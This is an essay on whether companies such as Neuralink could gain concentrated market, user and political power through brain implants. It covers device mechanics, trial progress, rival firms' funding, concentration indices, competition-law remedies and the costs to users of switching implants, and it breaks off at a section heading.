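# Ethical and social objections to concentrated power in companies such as Neuralink

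## Brain implants, Neuralink and what is meant by concentrated power

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device inside or outside the skull that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. Neuralink, a US company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, makes surgically implanted BCIs and is testing them in people with paralysis or severe speech loss. Ethical debate about such companies has centred on the privacy of brain data, the autonomy of users and the risks of surgery, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*. Critics also fear that a company in control of advanced brain implants, advanced AI, or both could acquire concentrated power, meaning that one person or a few could decide matters that affect many people, who could neither contest the decisions nor remove those making them.

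The weight the objection deserves depends partly on what the devices do now, which is much less than their makers predict they will do.

### From electrode to command

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, and large groups of them also produce slower changes in voltage. Electrodes close to the cells measure both, and every implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) starts from those measurements, according to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review of the engineering.

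Neuralink's implant, the N1, is about the size of a US quarter. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the surgery on its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot then sewed threads into his motor cortex, the brain region that directs voluntary movement. The N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, and sends the recorded signals wirelessly to software outside the body, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026).

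The decoder is the software that turns recorded neural activity into commands, text or speech. If a spinal cord injury has paralyzed a user's hand, trying to move it still makes cells in the motor cortex fire much as they did before the injury. The decoder estimates from the pattern of firing where the user wants the cursor to go, and the computer receives a command like one from a mouse. Participants begin by attempting the hand movement and stop thinking about the hand after some minutes, according to Tesla Mag (2026), a French site that compiles Neuralink's own announcements. To type, some participants imagine moving one of ten fingers, each of which stands for a letter.

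The N1's decoder detects intended movements, which is a long way from reading thoughts in the everyday sense. BCIs for speech come closer. Most detect a person's attempt to speak, but research teams have also begun to decode "inner speech", words a person thinks without trying to say them, as Swetlitz, Rai and Tong reported in a Bloomberg explainer in May 2026.

A decoder also needs upkeep because the signals that an electrode picks up change over time. One that worked last week may need recalibrating. In October 2026 Neuralink reported partly solving this by first training the software on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings, meaning recordings with no note of what the person was trying to do. It said the resulting decoders worked for weeks without recalibration. A user therefore relies on the company's software and its large store of recordings as well as the implant.

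### Reading and writing, treatment and enhancement

Everything above concerns reading, which means recording neural activity. Writing means changing that activity through stimulation. Doctors have used a fairly crude form of it, deep brain stimulation, for decades to reduce tremor in Parkinson's disease. Neuralink's planned writing device, Blindsight, is for blind people. A camera in a pair of glasses captures a scene, a processor converts it into patterns of stimulation, and electrodes deliver those patterns to the visual cortex. In June 2025, a Neuralink engineer reported that in more than two-thirds of trials, stimulation made monkeys look towards a target that was not there. The company had reported no human Blindsight implant by November 2026, and Musk wrote on 3 December only that the first would come "soon", according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral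 de Neuralink* (2026).

Some brain implants both record brain activity and stimulate the brain. The 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes the whole field as moving toward this two-way design, in which a device decodes activity and responds with targeted stimulation. As early as 2021, Neuralink's engineers described a chip that could record and stimulate through 1,024 electrodes. The distinction between recording and stimulation matters for the objection about power because a company could learn things about its users from recording alone, but would need stimulation to alter their perceptions or moods directly.

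Implants are only one branch of the technology. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, also counts devices worn on the head as BCIs, and some companies place electrodes on the brain's surface or inside a blood vessel. Engineers still argue about how close to the brain a device has to be. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained Brain2Qwerty v2 to decode typed sentences from outside the skull, using data from nine volunteers who each spent ten hours in a magnetoencephalography machine, which senses the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Headsets could reach far more people than surgery can, and wearers can take them off. An implant ties its user closely to one manufacturer and can be removed only by another operation.

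The last distinction is between treatment, which restores an ability that illness or injury took away, and enhancement, which adds to what healthy people can do. GAO's *Science &amp; Tech Spotlight* (2022) raised the worry that enhancement would give some users an unfair advantage. Neuralink's trials are all for treatment, but Musk's ambitions include enhancement. He has suggested that later versions of Blindsight could let people see infrared and ultraviolet light, and on 30 October 2026 he predicted that within a few years the company's implant would carry information faster than anyone can speak or type. Tesla Mag pointed out that Neuralink has published no date or figure to support that forecast.

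### Neuralink in December 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin human tests in May 2023, and Arbaugh received his implant on 28 January 2024. Three people had implants a year later. Neuralink reported 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters, and by then it was running trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The London hospital group that hosts the British trial has also confirmed it, in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

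On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had permitted a pivotal trial, named LINK, in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Earlier trials tested the device's feasibility. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence of safety and effectiveness that a regulator needs before it can approve a device for sale. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), LINK will measure how well participants control digital devices, with attention to independence in daily life, and how the implant holds up over time. The company said it had "30+ participants" in total but did not say how many people LINK would enrol or how long it would run.

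Headlines about "FDA approval" are easy to misread. Silverman (2026) explained in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency approved a trial, and that even a successful trial would not automatically bring permission to sell. Neuralink itself states in *Restore independence through clinical trials* that its devices are investigational and that no regulator has approved them.

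The performance figures come mostly from Neuralink. Its main measure is bits per second, the rate at which a user conveys choices to a computer. Picking the right square out of 1,024 once a second, for example, is ten bits per second. Neuralink says that able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, that several participants have reached that range, and that one of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. The company's record, from October 2026, is 11.32. If the comparison is fair, a device meant as treatment has already slightly outperformed able-bodied mouse users at this one narrow task. For typing by imagined finger movements, the company reports up to 40 words a minute, and in its speech trial, VOICE, it is aiming for 140, the pace of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink also says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused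 by the device.

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, used a speech BCI from the University of California, Davis, at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. UC Davis Health (2026) reported that he averaged 56 words a minute with 256 electrodes, a quarter as many as the N1 has. The team published its results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. His is one case, and decoding attempted speech is a different task from decoding finger movements, so the two speeds cannot be used to rank the systems. Still, they suggest that Neuralink is one capable group among several. Independent scientists do not have enough published data to rank the systems properly, a gap that Swetlitz and colleagues noted for the field as a whole.

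### The objection, and the three kinds of power in it

In January 2026 the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association published an editorial, *Tech oligarchs on the brain*, that states the objection broadly. The title refers to *tekoligark*, the Norwegian Language Council's word of the year for 2025, which describes the very rich few who exercise what the editorial calls "near-total control over digital technology". The editorial argues that the owners of Facebook, Instagram and X collect data on what people do, and that the data increase their profits, "enabling them to exert even more influence, including over political processes". It says men of the same class are now investing in neurotechnology, and names Musk's Neuralink, Merge Labs, which belongs to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Synchron, which Jeff Bezos partly owns. It accepts that neurotechnology could do much for people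 with brain injuries and neurological disorders, but calls for regulation, above all of who owns neural data (recordings of nervous-system activity and what can be inferred from them). It argues that society failed to control these men's power over social media and should not let them have "the same power or ownership over data obtained directly from our brains".

Some of the editorial's evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from devices other than Neuralink's N1 implant. The studies it cites on detecting sexual orientation and political ideology used brain imaging, and the work on reconstructing mental images used electroencephalography, which records through electrodes on the scalp. The editorial acknowledges that the N1 reaches only the motor cortex. Its suggestion that implants might decode subconscious processes within a few years is a prediction.

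The more serious problem is that "power" means at least three things in this argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Power over a market is a company's ability to set prices and terms because buyers have no other supplier. It depends on how many other firms can offer a comparable device. Patients, hospitals and insurers would face this power before any operation.

A company gains power over users once they have its implant, and Arbaugh's case shows that neither the company nor its market needs to be large. About a month after his surgery, the implant lost much of its function. He assumed the software was at fault until Neuralink's team told him it was the hardware. By the company's analysis, 85 percent of the threads had moved out of position. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* reports that the public learned of the problem only on 8 May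 2024, months after the team had detected it. In a chart Neuralink (2024) published, his best daily rate fell from 8 bits per second to 2, then slowly returned to about 8. Nothing suggests bad faith, and the company restored his control of the cursor. But he had to rely on the manufacturer to find out what was wrong with the implant in his head, and he would have had to do so even if there had been a second supplier on the market.

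Power over public decisions is influence on laws, regulators, elections and what the public gets to hear. Musk's power of this kind comes largely from sources other than Neuralink. For instance, he owns X, where Neuralink announced its pivotal trial, and he would still own it if Neuralink closed. According to the editorial, one kind of power produces another, with data leading to profit and profit to political influence. This is plausible for platforms with enormous audiences, but nobody has yet been able to observe it in a maker of implants.

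A firm with some thirty implanted users has little power today when set against these three. It has no product on sale, so it cannot dictate prices. Its participants pay nothing and may leave the study when they like, but leaving does not remove the device, and those thirty people already depend on it. Any political influence its owner has did not come from implants. The objection therefore concerns a possible future in which regulators approve the device, surgery becomes quick and cheap enough for thousands of people, healthy people start to want the implant, and few suppliers remain.

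Neuralink does intend to follow most of that path. Documents that Bloomberg reviewed set a target of 20,000 implants a year by 2031, and on the last day of 2025 Musk said Neuralink would begin mass production and fully automated surgery in 2026. Progress has been much slower. Between late January and late November 2026, the number of participants rose from 21 to more than 30, or one or two a month, and the 2031 target would require roughly a thousand times that rate. Blindsight has also lagged. In January Musk said it was ready for human trials, pending approval, and in December he was still promising the first implant.

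A slow start gives legislators time. The editorial's comparison with social media is largely about timing, since governments began regulating the platforms after billions of people had joined them. A rule on neural data would be far easier to impose on a company with thirty users and no product on sale. But lawmakers acting this early would have to guess which uses will matter. Rules that suit a supervised trial in people with ALS may fit a consumer device badly, or keep a useful treatment from patients who have few others.

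## How the market for brain implants could narrow to a few firms

Patients who need an older kind of implant already have few suppliers to choose from. Medtronic, Abbott and Boston Scientific supply most of the deep brain stimulators in the United States. Cochlear, Advanced Bionics and MED-EL supply most of the world's cochlear implants, which restore hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. BCIs differ from both, mainly in relying much more on software, but a new BCI maker faces much the same obstacles.

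### The barriers to entry

Money is the most obvious obstacle. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, which covers 271 companies as of January 2025, medical firms had raised nearly five times as much on average as consumer firms, though a few very large funding rounds pull that average up. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) records $4.32 billion invested in or promised to 31 makers of implants and closely related devices. Four of them, Neuralink, Science Corporation, Precision Neuroscience and Synchron, account for about 62 percent of it.

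Money does little to shorten the trials. Long-term brain implants generally fall into Class III, the FDA's category for the riskiest devices, and a maker normally has to prove safety and effectiveness with its own patients. Nevro, which makes a spinal cord stimulator for pain, started in 2006 and won European approval in 2010 and FDA approval in 2015, according to an announcement by Precision Neuroscience (2026), which had just hired Nevro's founder as its president. Transcranial magnetic stimulation took longer, even though it needs no surgery. The Centre for Future Generations dates the first medical paper on it to 1985 and FDA approval to 2008. Synchron, founded in 2012, has not yet begun a pivotal trial.

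After a device is approved, insurers still have to agree to pay for it. Nevro built a 40-person team to handle pricing, insurance coverage and patients' access to its device.

Makers of devices for rare conditions have a shorter route to market. The FDA's humanitarian device exemption lets them sell a device that is reasonably safe and probably beneficial, without full proof that it works, if the condition affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. Science hopes to use the exemption to bring its retinal implant, PRIMA, to American patients. The FDA has agreed that advanced macular degeneration in both eyes is rare enough for the company to apply, according to UA.News' *Medtech startup Science raises $400 million at a $3.5 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

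The effect of patents is harder to judge. They last 20 years from filing and could let an early firm keep others from copying its electrodes or insertion method. Firms have had little chance to use them this way so far, because US law allows a company to use a patented invention in work aimed at FDA approval. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Eli Lilly v. Medtronic* (1990) that this covers medical devices, so many lawsuits have to wait until a rival starts selling. The variety of designs also suggests that firms can work around one another's patents. Neuralink inserts threads into the cortex, Precision lays a thin film on its surface, and Synchron passes a mesh tube up the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. If one of these designs proved clearly better than the others, its patents would matter far more.

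The surgical barrier also depends on the design. Neuralink's threads are too fine and flexible for a surgeon to place by hand, so the company uses its own R1 robot, as Silverman notes. A rival with similar threads would have to obtain a comparable robot, convince regulators that it was safe, and teach hospitals to use it. Synchron doesn't need a robot, because doctors who treat blood vessels already know how to guide a catheter. In September Precision Neuroscience (2026) reported more than 100 procedures with its film at 18 medical institutions. A later entrant would be asking busy surgeons at those institutions to learn a second system.

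Manufacturing could also narrow the market. Parts that must survive in the body for years are difficult to buy, and several firms have chosen to make their own. Precision owns an electrode factory in Texas. Synchron is bringing in-house the production of its leads, the cables between electrodes and electronics, after trouble with them halted enrolment in its trial, according to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026).

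Neuralink has taken vertical integration furthest, owning successive stages of production that separate firms could handle. It designs the implant and its threads, builds the robot, writes the decoder and sponsors the trials. This arrangement has clear benefits for patients. When Arbaugh's threads slipped out of place, the same company understood the hardware and could change how the software processed the remaining signals. If different companies had supplied the electrodes and decoder, he might have waited while they argued over whose product had failed.

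Integration also makes entry more expensive for everyone else. If every maker has its own robot, factory and decoder, an inventor with a better electrode has no existing system to fit it into and must raise money for all the other parts too.

### The field in late 2026

Neuralink has raised far more money than any rival, but estimates of its value differ. Forge's *Neuralink IPO* lists a valuation of $9.62 billion at its last priced funding round, in 2025. Other reports give $9 billion, probably because they exclude the new money invested in that round. Evidence of the company's value since then has come from secondary sales, in which employees and early backers sell shares to other investors.

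*马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) relays a July Business Insider report that recent trades valued Neuralink at up to $42 billion. Business Insider drew on documents and a person familiar with the trades. Caplight, a research firm that tracks private share sales, estimated a range of $29 billion to $42 billion over the preceding months and said some investors had tried to buy shares at a valuation close to $60 billion.

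These prices are shaky. Kitco's *Musk's Neuralink valued at about $5 bln despite long road to market* (2023), reporting an earlier set of trades, noted that few such shares change hands and that the sales lack the wider agreement on price that a funding round or stock market listing brings. Nasdaq Private Market's *Neuralink Stock* (2026) estimated a share at $285.25 on 2 November, but the last trade was at $234. The highest bid was $260.80 and the lowest offer $188.50, and on an ordinary exchange that buyer and seller would have traded at once. Sellers on the platform need Neuralink's permission, which may partly explain these odd prices. *Neuralink*, from the trading platform Augment, estimates the company's value at about $56.6 billion for the second quarter, well above Caplight's range.

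Some investors also want Neuralink shares more because of Musk than because of brain implants. SpaceX, his rocket company, listed its shares in June, and one venture capitalist said several clients wanted Neuralink stock at any price, according to 金融界's *投资者争相买入马斯克旗下资产* (2026). Fortune's *As SpaceX goes public a 100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning* (2026) had called the earlier secondary trade in SpaceX shares "overheated and shadowy". Buyers of Neuralink shares were also betting on forecasts. In July, Musk said he was aiming for 1,000 implants by the end of 2026, but in late November the company was still far short of that.

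A high share price matters for competition even if it overstates the company's value. Neuralink receives no money when existing shareholders sell their shares. But if it could sell new shares at a $42 billion valuation, selling one percent of the company would raise $420 million, more than Synchron has ever raised.

Two of Neuralink's main rivals were co-founded by people who had helped to lead or start Neuralink. Max Hodak, its former president, co-founded Science in 2021. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reports that Science raised $400 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and attributes the valuation to a person familiar with the deal. Science's product PRIMA has approval and is already available in Germany. Benjamin Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, also co-founded Precision. It raised $250 million in September at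 a valuation of just over $1 billion, a figure that Dina (2026), in *'The brain can recover'*, takes from The New York Times.

Synchron has raised $345 million in total, and investors valued it at nearly $1 billion after its funding round in autumn 2025. Ten people received the first version of its device, and one of them used it for more than five years, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Paradromics, a Texas company working on restoring speech, reports $180 million in funding, including federal money.

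| Firm | Money raised | Latest reported valuation | People who have received a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $1.24 billion | $29–42 billion (share sales) | more than 30 |
| Science | $703 million | $3.5 billion | 38 in PRIMA's main European trial |
| Precision | $430 million | just over $1 billion | more than 100 procedures, all temporary |
| Synchron | $345 million | nearly $1 billion | 10 with the first version |

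*Sau AI, các tỷ phú công nghệ lao vào cuộc đua mới*, a Vietnamese report on investment in the field, describes all of Precision's 100-plus procedures as temporary. The FDA cleared the company's film in April 2025 for up to 30 days of use.

China has a growing industry of its own. PL Neuro lists at least eight Chinese firms that have together raised roughly $820 million, the largest of them Neuracle Technology with $127 million. China was also the first country to put a medical implant of this kind on the market, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*. This widens choice for patients in China, but it won't for American patients until a Chinese maker wins FDA approval. Even with many firms worldwide, each country could still have only one or two suppliers.

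### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 60 percent and four at 10 percent each scores 4,000, twice as much as a market with five equal firms. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points.

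Neuralink, Precision and Synchron all want to let paralyzed people control computers, so it is reasonable to treat them as one market for a trial calculation. Science is excluded because its PRIMA implant treats blindness, not paralysis. The index can be calculated first from valuations, with Neuralink at $42 billion and the other two rounded to $1 billion each, and then from the number of patient procedures.

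| Measure | Neuralink | Precision | Synchron | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 95.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9,122 |
| Patient procedures (30, 100 and 10) | 21.4% | 71.4% | 7.1% | 5,612 |

Both results are far above 1,800, but the leading firm differs. Neuralink is close to a monopoly by valuation, while Precision is more than three times its size by procedures. Leaving out Precision's temporary placements barely changes the index, which becomes 6,250, but it puts Neuralink first with a 75 percent share and leaves Synchron with 25 percent.

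Neither calculation measures market share, which is a firm's share of what customers buy. A valuation reflects investors' expectations of future sales, which for Neuralink include products such as Blindsight that the other firms in the table do not make. The number of procedures reflects how many people regulators have allowed a company to treat and how long its device may stay implanted. Participants in free trials also have not chosen a supplier on price.

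The Herfindahl-Hirschman score depends even more on which firms are counted than on how their shares are measured. Three firms cannot score below 3,333, so any three-firm market looks highly concentrated. Counting all 31 companies in PL Neuro's index, with shares based on money raised, gives a score of only about 1,330. That figure errs in the other direction, understating concentration, because it treats Chinese start-ups, retinal implants and ultrasound devices as substitutes for one another.

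A regulator would face this problem when two firms wanted to merge. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If Precision bought Synchron, the index would rise by about 10 points with shares measured by valuation and by about 1,020 with shares measured by procedures. A regulator would allow the deal under the first measure but presume it harmful under the second.

### What competition law can do

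Merger review is the most developed tool. In the United States, buyers must notify the antitrust agencies of most deals above $133.9 million, the threshold for 2026, and then wait before completing them. Buying any of the four firms in the first table would cost well over that. Section 7 of the Clayton Act also lets the agencies challenge smaller deals that may substantially lessen competition.

A US court can block a merger even if the competing products are not yet on sale. In January 2026, at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal court blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. Edwards already owned JC Medical, and JC Medical and JenaValve were both running US trials of devices for the same heart-valve disease. The FDA had approved neither device when the FTC sued. The same reasoning would apply to a merger of two implant makers with competing trials. It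 does not depend on the doubtful market shares above, because the number of firms with a device in trials is easy to count.

Europe is less well prepared. The EU's Merger Regulation uses turnover tests, and even the lower of the two requires at least two of the companies to have more than €100 million each in EU turnover. No BCI start-up is near that. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the European Commission could not take up deals referred by national authorities that had no power to review them under their own law. Germany and Austria also have tests based on the price of a deal, so they could review some purchases that the Commission cannot.

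Strict merger control may reduce investment in start-ups, because most investors in them hope to sell to a larger company. Merger review also largely ignores small passive stakes. ARK Invest has put money into both Neuralink and Precision, and the Ackman Oxman Institute, a brain research centre in New York, has backed both Precision and Science. Such stakes probably give little control, but they leave the field with fewer independent owners than the number of companies suggests.

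Exclusive contracts could close a market without any merger. A leading maker might pay hospitals to implant only its device, or sign an exclusive deal with the only factory able to make a vital part. The Clayton and Sherman Acts already forbid such deals when they shut rivals out of a substantial part of the market, and EU law restricts them too, most strictly for dominant firms. Enforcing these laws would keep hospitals and suppliers open to newcomers, but cases take years, and a start-up may not survive that long. Exclusivity also sometimes helps the smaller firm. Precision has a commercial partnership with Medtronic to integrate its technology with Medtronic's neurosurgical equipment, and a small company might need to promise exclusivity to win a partner like that. A sensible rule would therefore be much stricter for a dominant implant maker than for one trying to enter the market.

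None of this addresses vertical integration by itself. American courts rarely force a company to deal with its competitors, so Neuralink could lawfully reserve a surgical robot it had built for its own use. Structural separation would change that by barring one owner from holding two kinds of business at once. Congress did this to the railways in 1906 by barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A similar law for implants could make surgical robots a separate business that served every maker, or keep implant makers apart from companies that develop AI.

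No US or EU law requires implant makers to separate the implant from the robot or the software. A court can order a break-up after finding an illegal monopoly, but judges are reluctant to. In September 2025 a federal judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, even after ruling that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Separation would also have drawbacks for patients. While engineers are still discovering why devices fail, it could make faults slower to fix, and the fault in Synchron's leads has pushed that company towards more integration. The case for separation will be stronger once designs are stable.

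Compulsory patent licensing is a narrower measure that lets the owner keep the patent but requires them to let others use the invention for a fee. International trade rules allow it under certain conditions. The US government can use a patented invention, or let a contractor do so on its behalf, as long as it pays. For inventions made with federal grants, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also gives agencies "march-in rights", which let them require a licence if, for example, the owner fails to bring the invention into use. When the Commerce Department threatened to use these rights against Harvard in August 2025, no agency had ever used them.

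March-in rights could cover university work and perhaps some of Paradromics' inventions, but not whatever Neuralink developed with private money. A licence also gives a rival the right to make something but not the knowledge of how to manufacture it reliably, which may be the harder part. And if investors expected the government to license every successful design, fewer would fund designs that might fail.

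If the market shrank to one supplier, governments could regulate that firm like a water or electricity company. The firm would keep its monopoly but would have to serve every eligible patient on fair terms, at prices approved by a public body. Neither the United States nor the EU treats implant makers this way. The FDA does not regulate device prices. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, decides what it will pay but does not set the maker's prices for everyone else.

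For patients, the most valuable part might be a duty to keep maintaining devices already implanted. This kind of regulation has well-known drawbacks: the regulator depends on the company for information about its costs, a firm with guaranteed returns has less reason to economize, and a system built around one supplier tends to protect it from newcomers. These drawbacks are not worth accepting while several firms are still competing, but they are tolerable if only one is left.

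Public money could instead keep more suppliers in business. The Centre for Future Generations proposes an EU funding board to support projects through the gap between research and sale, joint purchasing by willing member states, and a shared platform on which companies and hospitals would develop common components. Of these, the platform would help newcomers the most, because it would reduce how much they have to build at once. Hensing and Schlecht (2025), in *Action Potentials*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, also call for European public funding, along with regular monitoring of the industry for chokepoints and unfair competition. Such monitoring would be cheap and could begin now.

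A university or non-profit body could go further and supply devices itself. The speech BCI that Harrell used at home came from a university, so public institutions can build good ones. Making thousands of them and supporting them for decades would be harder. The EU has set aside €300 million to encourage the purchase of new life-science products of every kind, which is less than a third of what Neuralink alone has raised. State supply would also put a government in charge of devices inside its citizens' heads, and not every government can be trusted with that.

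### Lively entry, and firms too small to last

One counterargument is that the market shows no sign of closing to competitors. Merge Labs appeared in 2025 and raised $252 million in its first announced round. Active Technology, a Chinese firm that PL Neuro dates to 2026, had raised about $118 million by early November. Science and Precision each raised hundreds of millions this autumn. Both have former Neuralink people behind them, so Neuralink has not been able to keep all its talent.

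The Centre for Future Generations' earlier data showed that only ten neurotechnology companies, three of them medical, had started since 2023, while investment kept growing. The Centre gave consolidation as one possible explanation, but said some new firms might not have announced themselves yet. The newer funding figures fit the second explanation better, at least for implants.

Investors are still funding Neuralink's rivals, which is a good argument against heavy intervention today, such as regulating Neuralink as a monopoly. It is much weaker evidence that the market will stay competitive. Starting a company is cheap compared with running a pivotal trial and then building a sales and support network, and most of these firms have yet to do either. The markets for deep brain stimulation and cochlear implants suggest that around three firms may get through these stages. The number of start-ups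 does support careful merger control now, since they can't become competitors later if a larger company buys them first.

The opposite worry is that small firms endanger patients, which would make a few rich suppliers safer than many poor ones. A company that cannot afford a proper trial may never show whether its device works, and one that goes bankrupt leaves people with implants that nobody maintains.

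This argument has some merit, and a case from hearing implants shows how regulators can take it into account. In 2022, the Danish hearing-aid company Demant decided to leave the implant business and sell its Oticon Medical division to Cochlear, the market leader. The UK's competition authority blocked the sale of the bone-conduction business but allowed Cochlear to buy the cochlear implant business. Cochlear thereby took on the care of roughly 20,000 people whose original supplier wanted to leave the market. US merger guidelines make a similar allowance for a failing firm if it has no realistic way to recover and has looked for a buyer who would do less harm to competition.

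The worry about abandonment can justify particular rescues, but it does not show that patients are generally better off with few suppliers. A large company can also drop a product line, as Demant did, and with fewer rivals left, another firm is less likely to take it over. Governments could address abandonment directly by requiring every firm to set aside money for support and removal before it implants anyone. Neuralink could easily afford this, but the deposit might prevent a company the size of Paradromics from running a trial, leaving patients with one fewer supplier. A common fund that each maker paid into as it implanted devices would burden newcomers less, although the surviving firms would have to pay for those that failed.

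## How implant users come to depend on the manufacturer

Competition protects patients best before surgery, while they can still choose another device. After surgery, it helps them much less, because switching suppliers usually means another operation.

### What ties a user to one maker

How hard an implant is to remove depends on its design. Precision's film lies on the surface of the brain, and *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues) describes it as engineered to be reversible. Neuralink's threads penetrate the cortex. Synchron's mesh tube resembles a stent, which doctors usually leave in place for life because the vessel wall gradually grows over it. Surgeons have little experience removing any of these implants after years of use. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found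 that data from retrieved implants are limited and that long-term monitoring of users is incomplete.

Older implants give some idea of the danger. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications on removing devices from the brain or spinal cord. Infection was the most common reason for removal. Sixty-seven publications mentioned it, with rates from 1.6 to 46.7 percent, and 44 reported hardware faults such as broken cables and dead batteries. Removal can also be dangerous. A few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died after losing their deep brain stimulators because their symptoms returned so severely.

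These findings apply poorly to BCIs, which only seven of the publications covered. An implant that only records brain activity does not control a disease, so removing it should not cause a crisis of that kind, though removing one that also stimulates the brain might.

A new implant needs a newly trained decoder, and for some uses the training is slow. NeuroVista, a Seattle company, tested a seizure-warning implant in 15 Australian patients. The signals took a couple of months to settle after surgery, and the researchers then needed recordings of about half a dozen seizures to tune the software to each patient, according to Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). Training for cursor control is much faster. One Neuralink participant reached the speed of a mouse user in his first week, so for people like him retraining may be a small part of the difficulty of changing implants.

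Implants also need upkeep. Signals drift, chargers and external processors wear out, and some implanted batteries have to be replaced surgically. Normally only the manufacturer has the source code and digital keys needed to change the implant's software. Arbaugh regained control of his cursor through a software change that probably only Neuralink could have made.

Implanted electrodes may outlast the company that made them. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports that 20 implants in 14 people in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial programme, picked up signals from neurons for up to 7.3 years. Of the 14 implants that researchers tested for decoding movement, 11 gave useful information throughout, although three of the 20 lost much of their signal in the first year. Durable electrodes spare people repeated brain surgery, but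 they also lengthen the time during which someone has to maintain the rest of the system.

The implant becomes part of the user's daily life. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first long-term participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, now uses her implant to talk through a synthesized voice, send texts and make phone calls. People with ALS tend to rely on an implant more over time because the disease takes away their other ways of communicating. One participant in a Synchron trial, who can no longer move their hands, said they were relieved that they could still text their wife if they lost their voice too. Many people with ALS can also communicate with eye-tracking equipment, but some eventually lose control of their eyes as well.

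### The price of leaving

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a supplier costs a user so much that the user stays on worse terms. A simple calculation shows how much worse those terms can get. Suppose a rival sells an equally good implant, and changing to it would cost S dollars today. The present maker charges C dollars a year more than the rival. Over n years, at a discount rate r (which makes later payments count for less), those extra charges are worth this much today:

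C × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

The user saves money by staying as long as that sum is smaller than S. The highest extra charge the maker can impose before the user leaves is therefore:

C = S × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The dollar figures in this example are invented. Switching costs $60,000, including $45,000 for surgery and hospital care and $15,000 for lost time and assistance while a new decoder is in training. At a 5 percent discount rate, $1 paid at the end of each of the next five years is worth $4.33 today. Dividing $60,000 by 4.33 gives about $13,900, so a user planning over five years would pay up to that much extra each year rather than switch.

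| Invented case, at a 5 percent discount rate | Cost of switching | Years of use ahead | Highest extra charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60,000 | 5 | $13,900 |
| User expects only two more years of use | $60,000 | 2 | $32,300 |
| New maker can reuse the old decoder, so no retraining | $45,000 | 5 | $10,400 |
| A fund pays for the surgery | $15,000 | 5 | $3,500 |

A manufacturer can charge the most to people with the least time left to live, because they have fewer years in which to recover the cost of switching. This is troubling because the first customers will include people with ALS, many of whom live only two to five years after diagnosis. A company could also impose worse terms without raising prices, such as by reserving its best decoder for subscribers or demanding wider rights over users' recordings.

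Lock-in might do less harm than the table suggests. An insurer or public health service will often pay the bill, and it can bargain for thousands of users at once. Makers that expect to profit from users later may also compete for them by selling the implant cheaply, which gives patients some of that money in advance. But patients benefit from this only if they can foresee the later charges or get the company to set them by contract.

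In other respects, the calculation understates users' dependence on the manufacturer. It assumes that an equally good rival device exists and that users would have brain surgery again to save money. Many would not, and where no comparable device exists, users must either pay or lose the function.

So far, this kind of overcharging is only a prediction. The harm implant users have suffered came from companies that could no longer support them.

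### Second Sight, NeuroVista and Synchron

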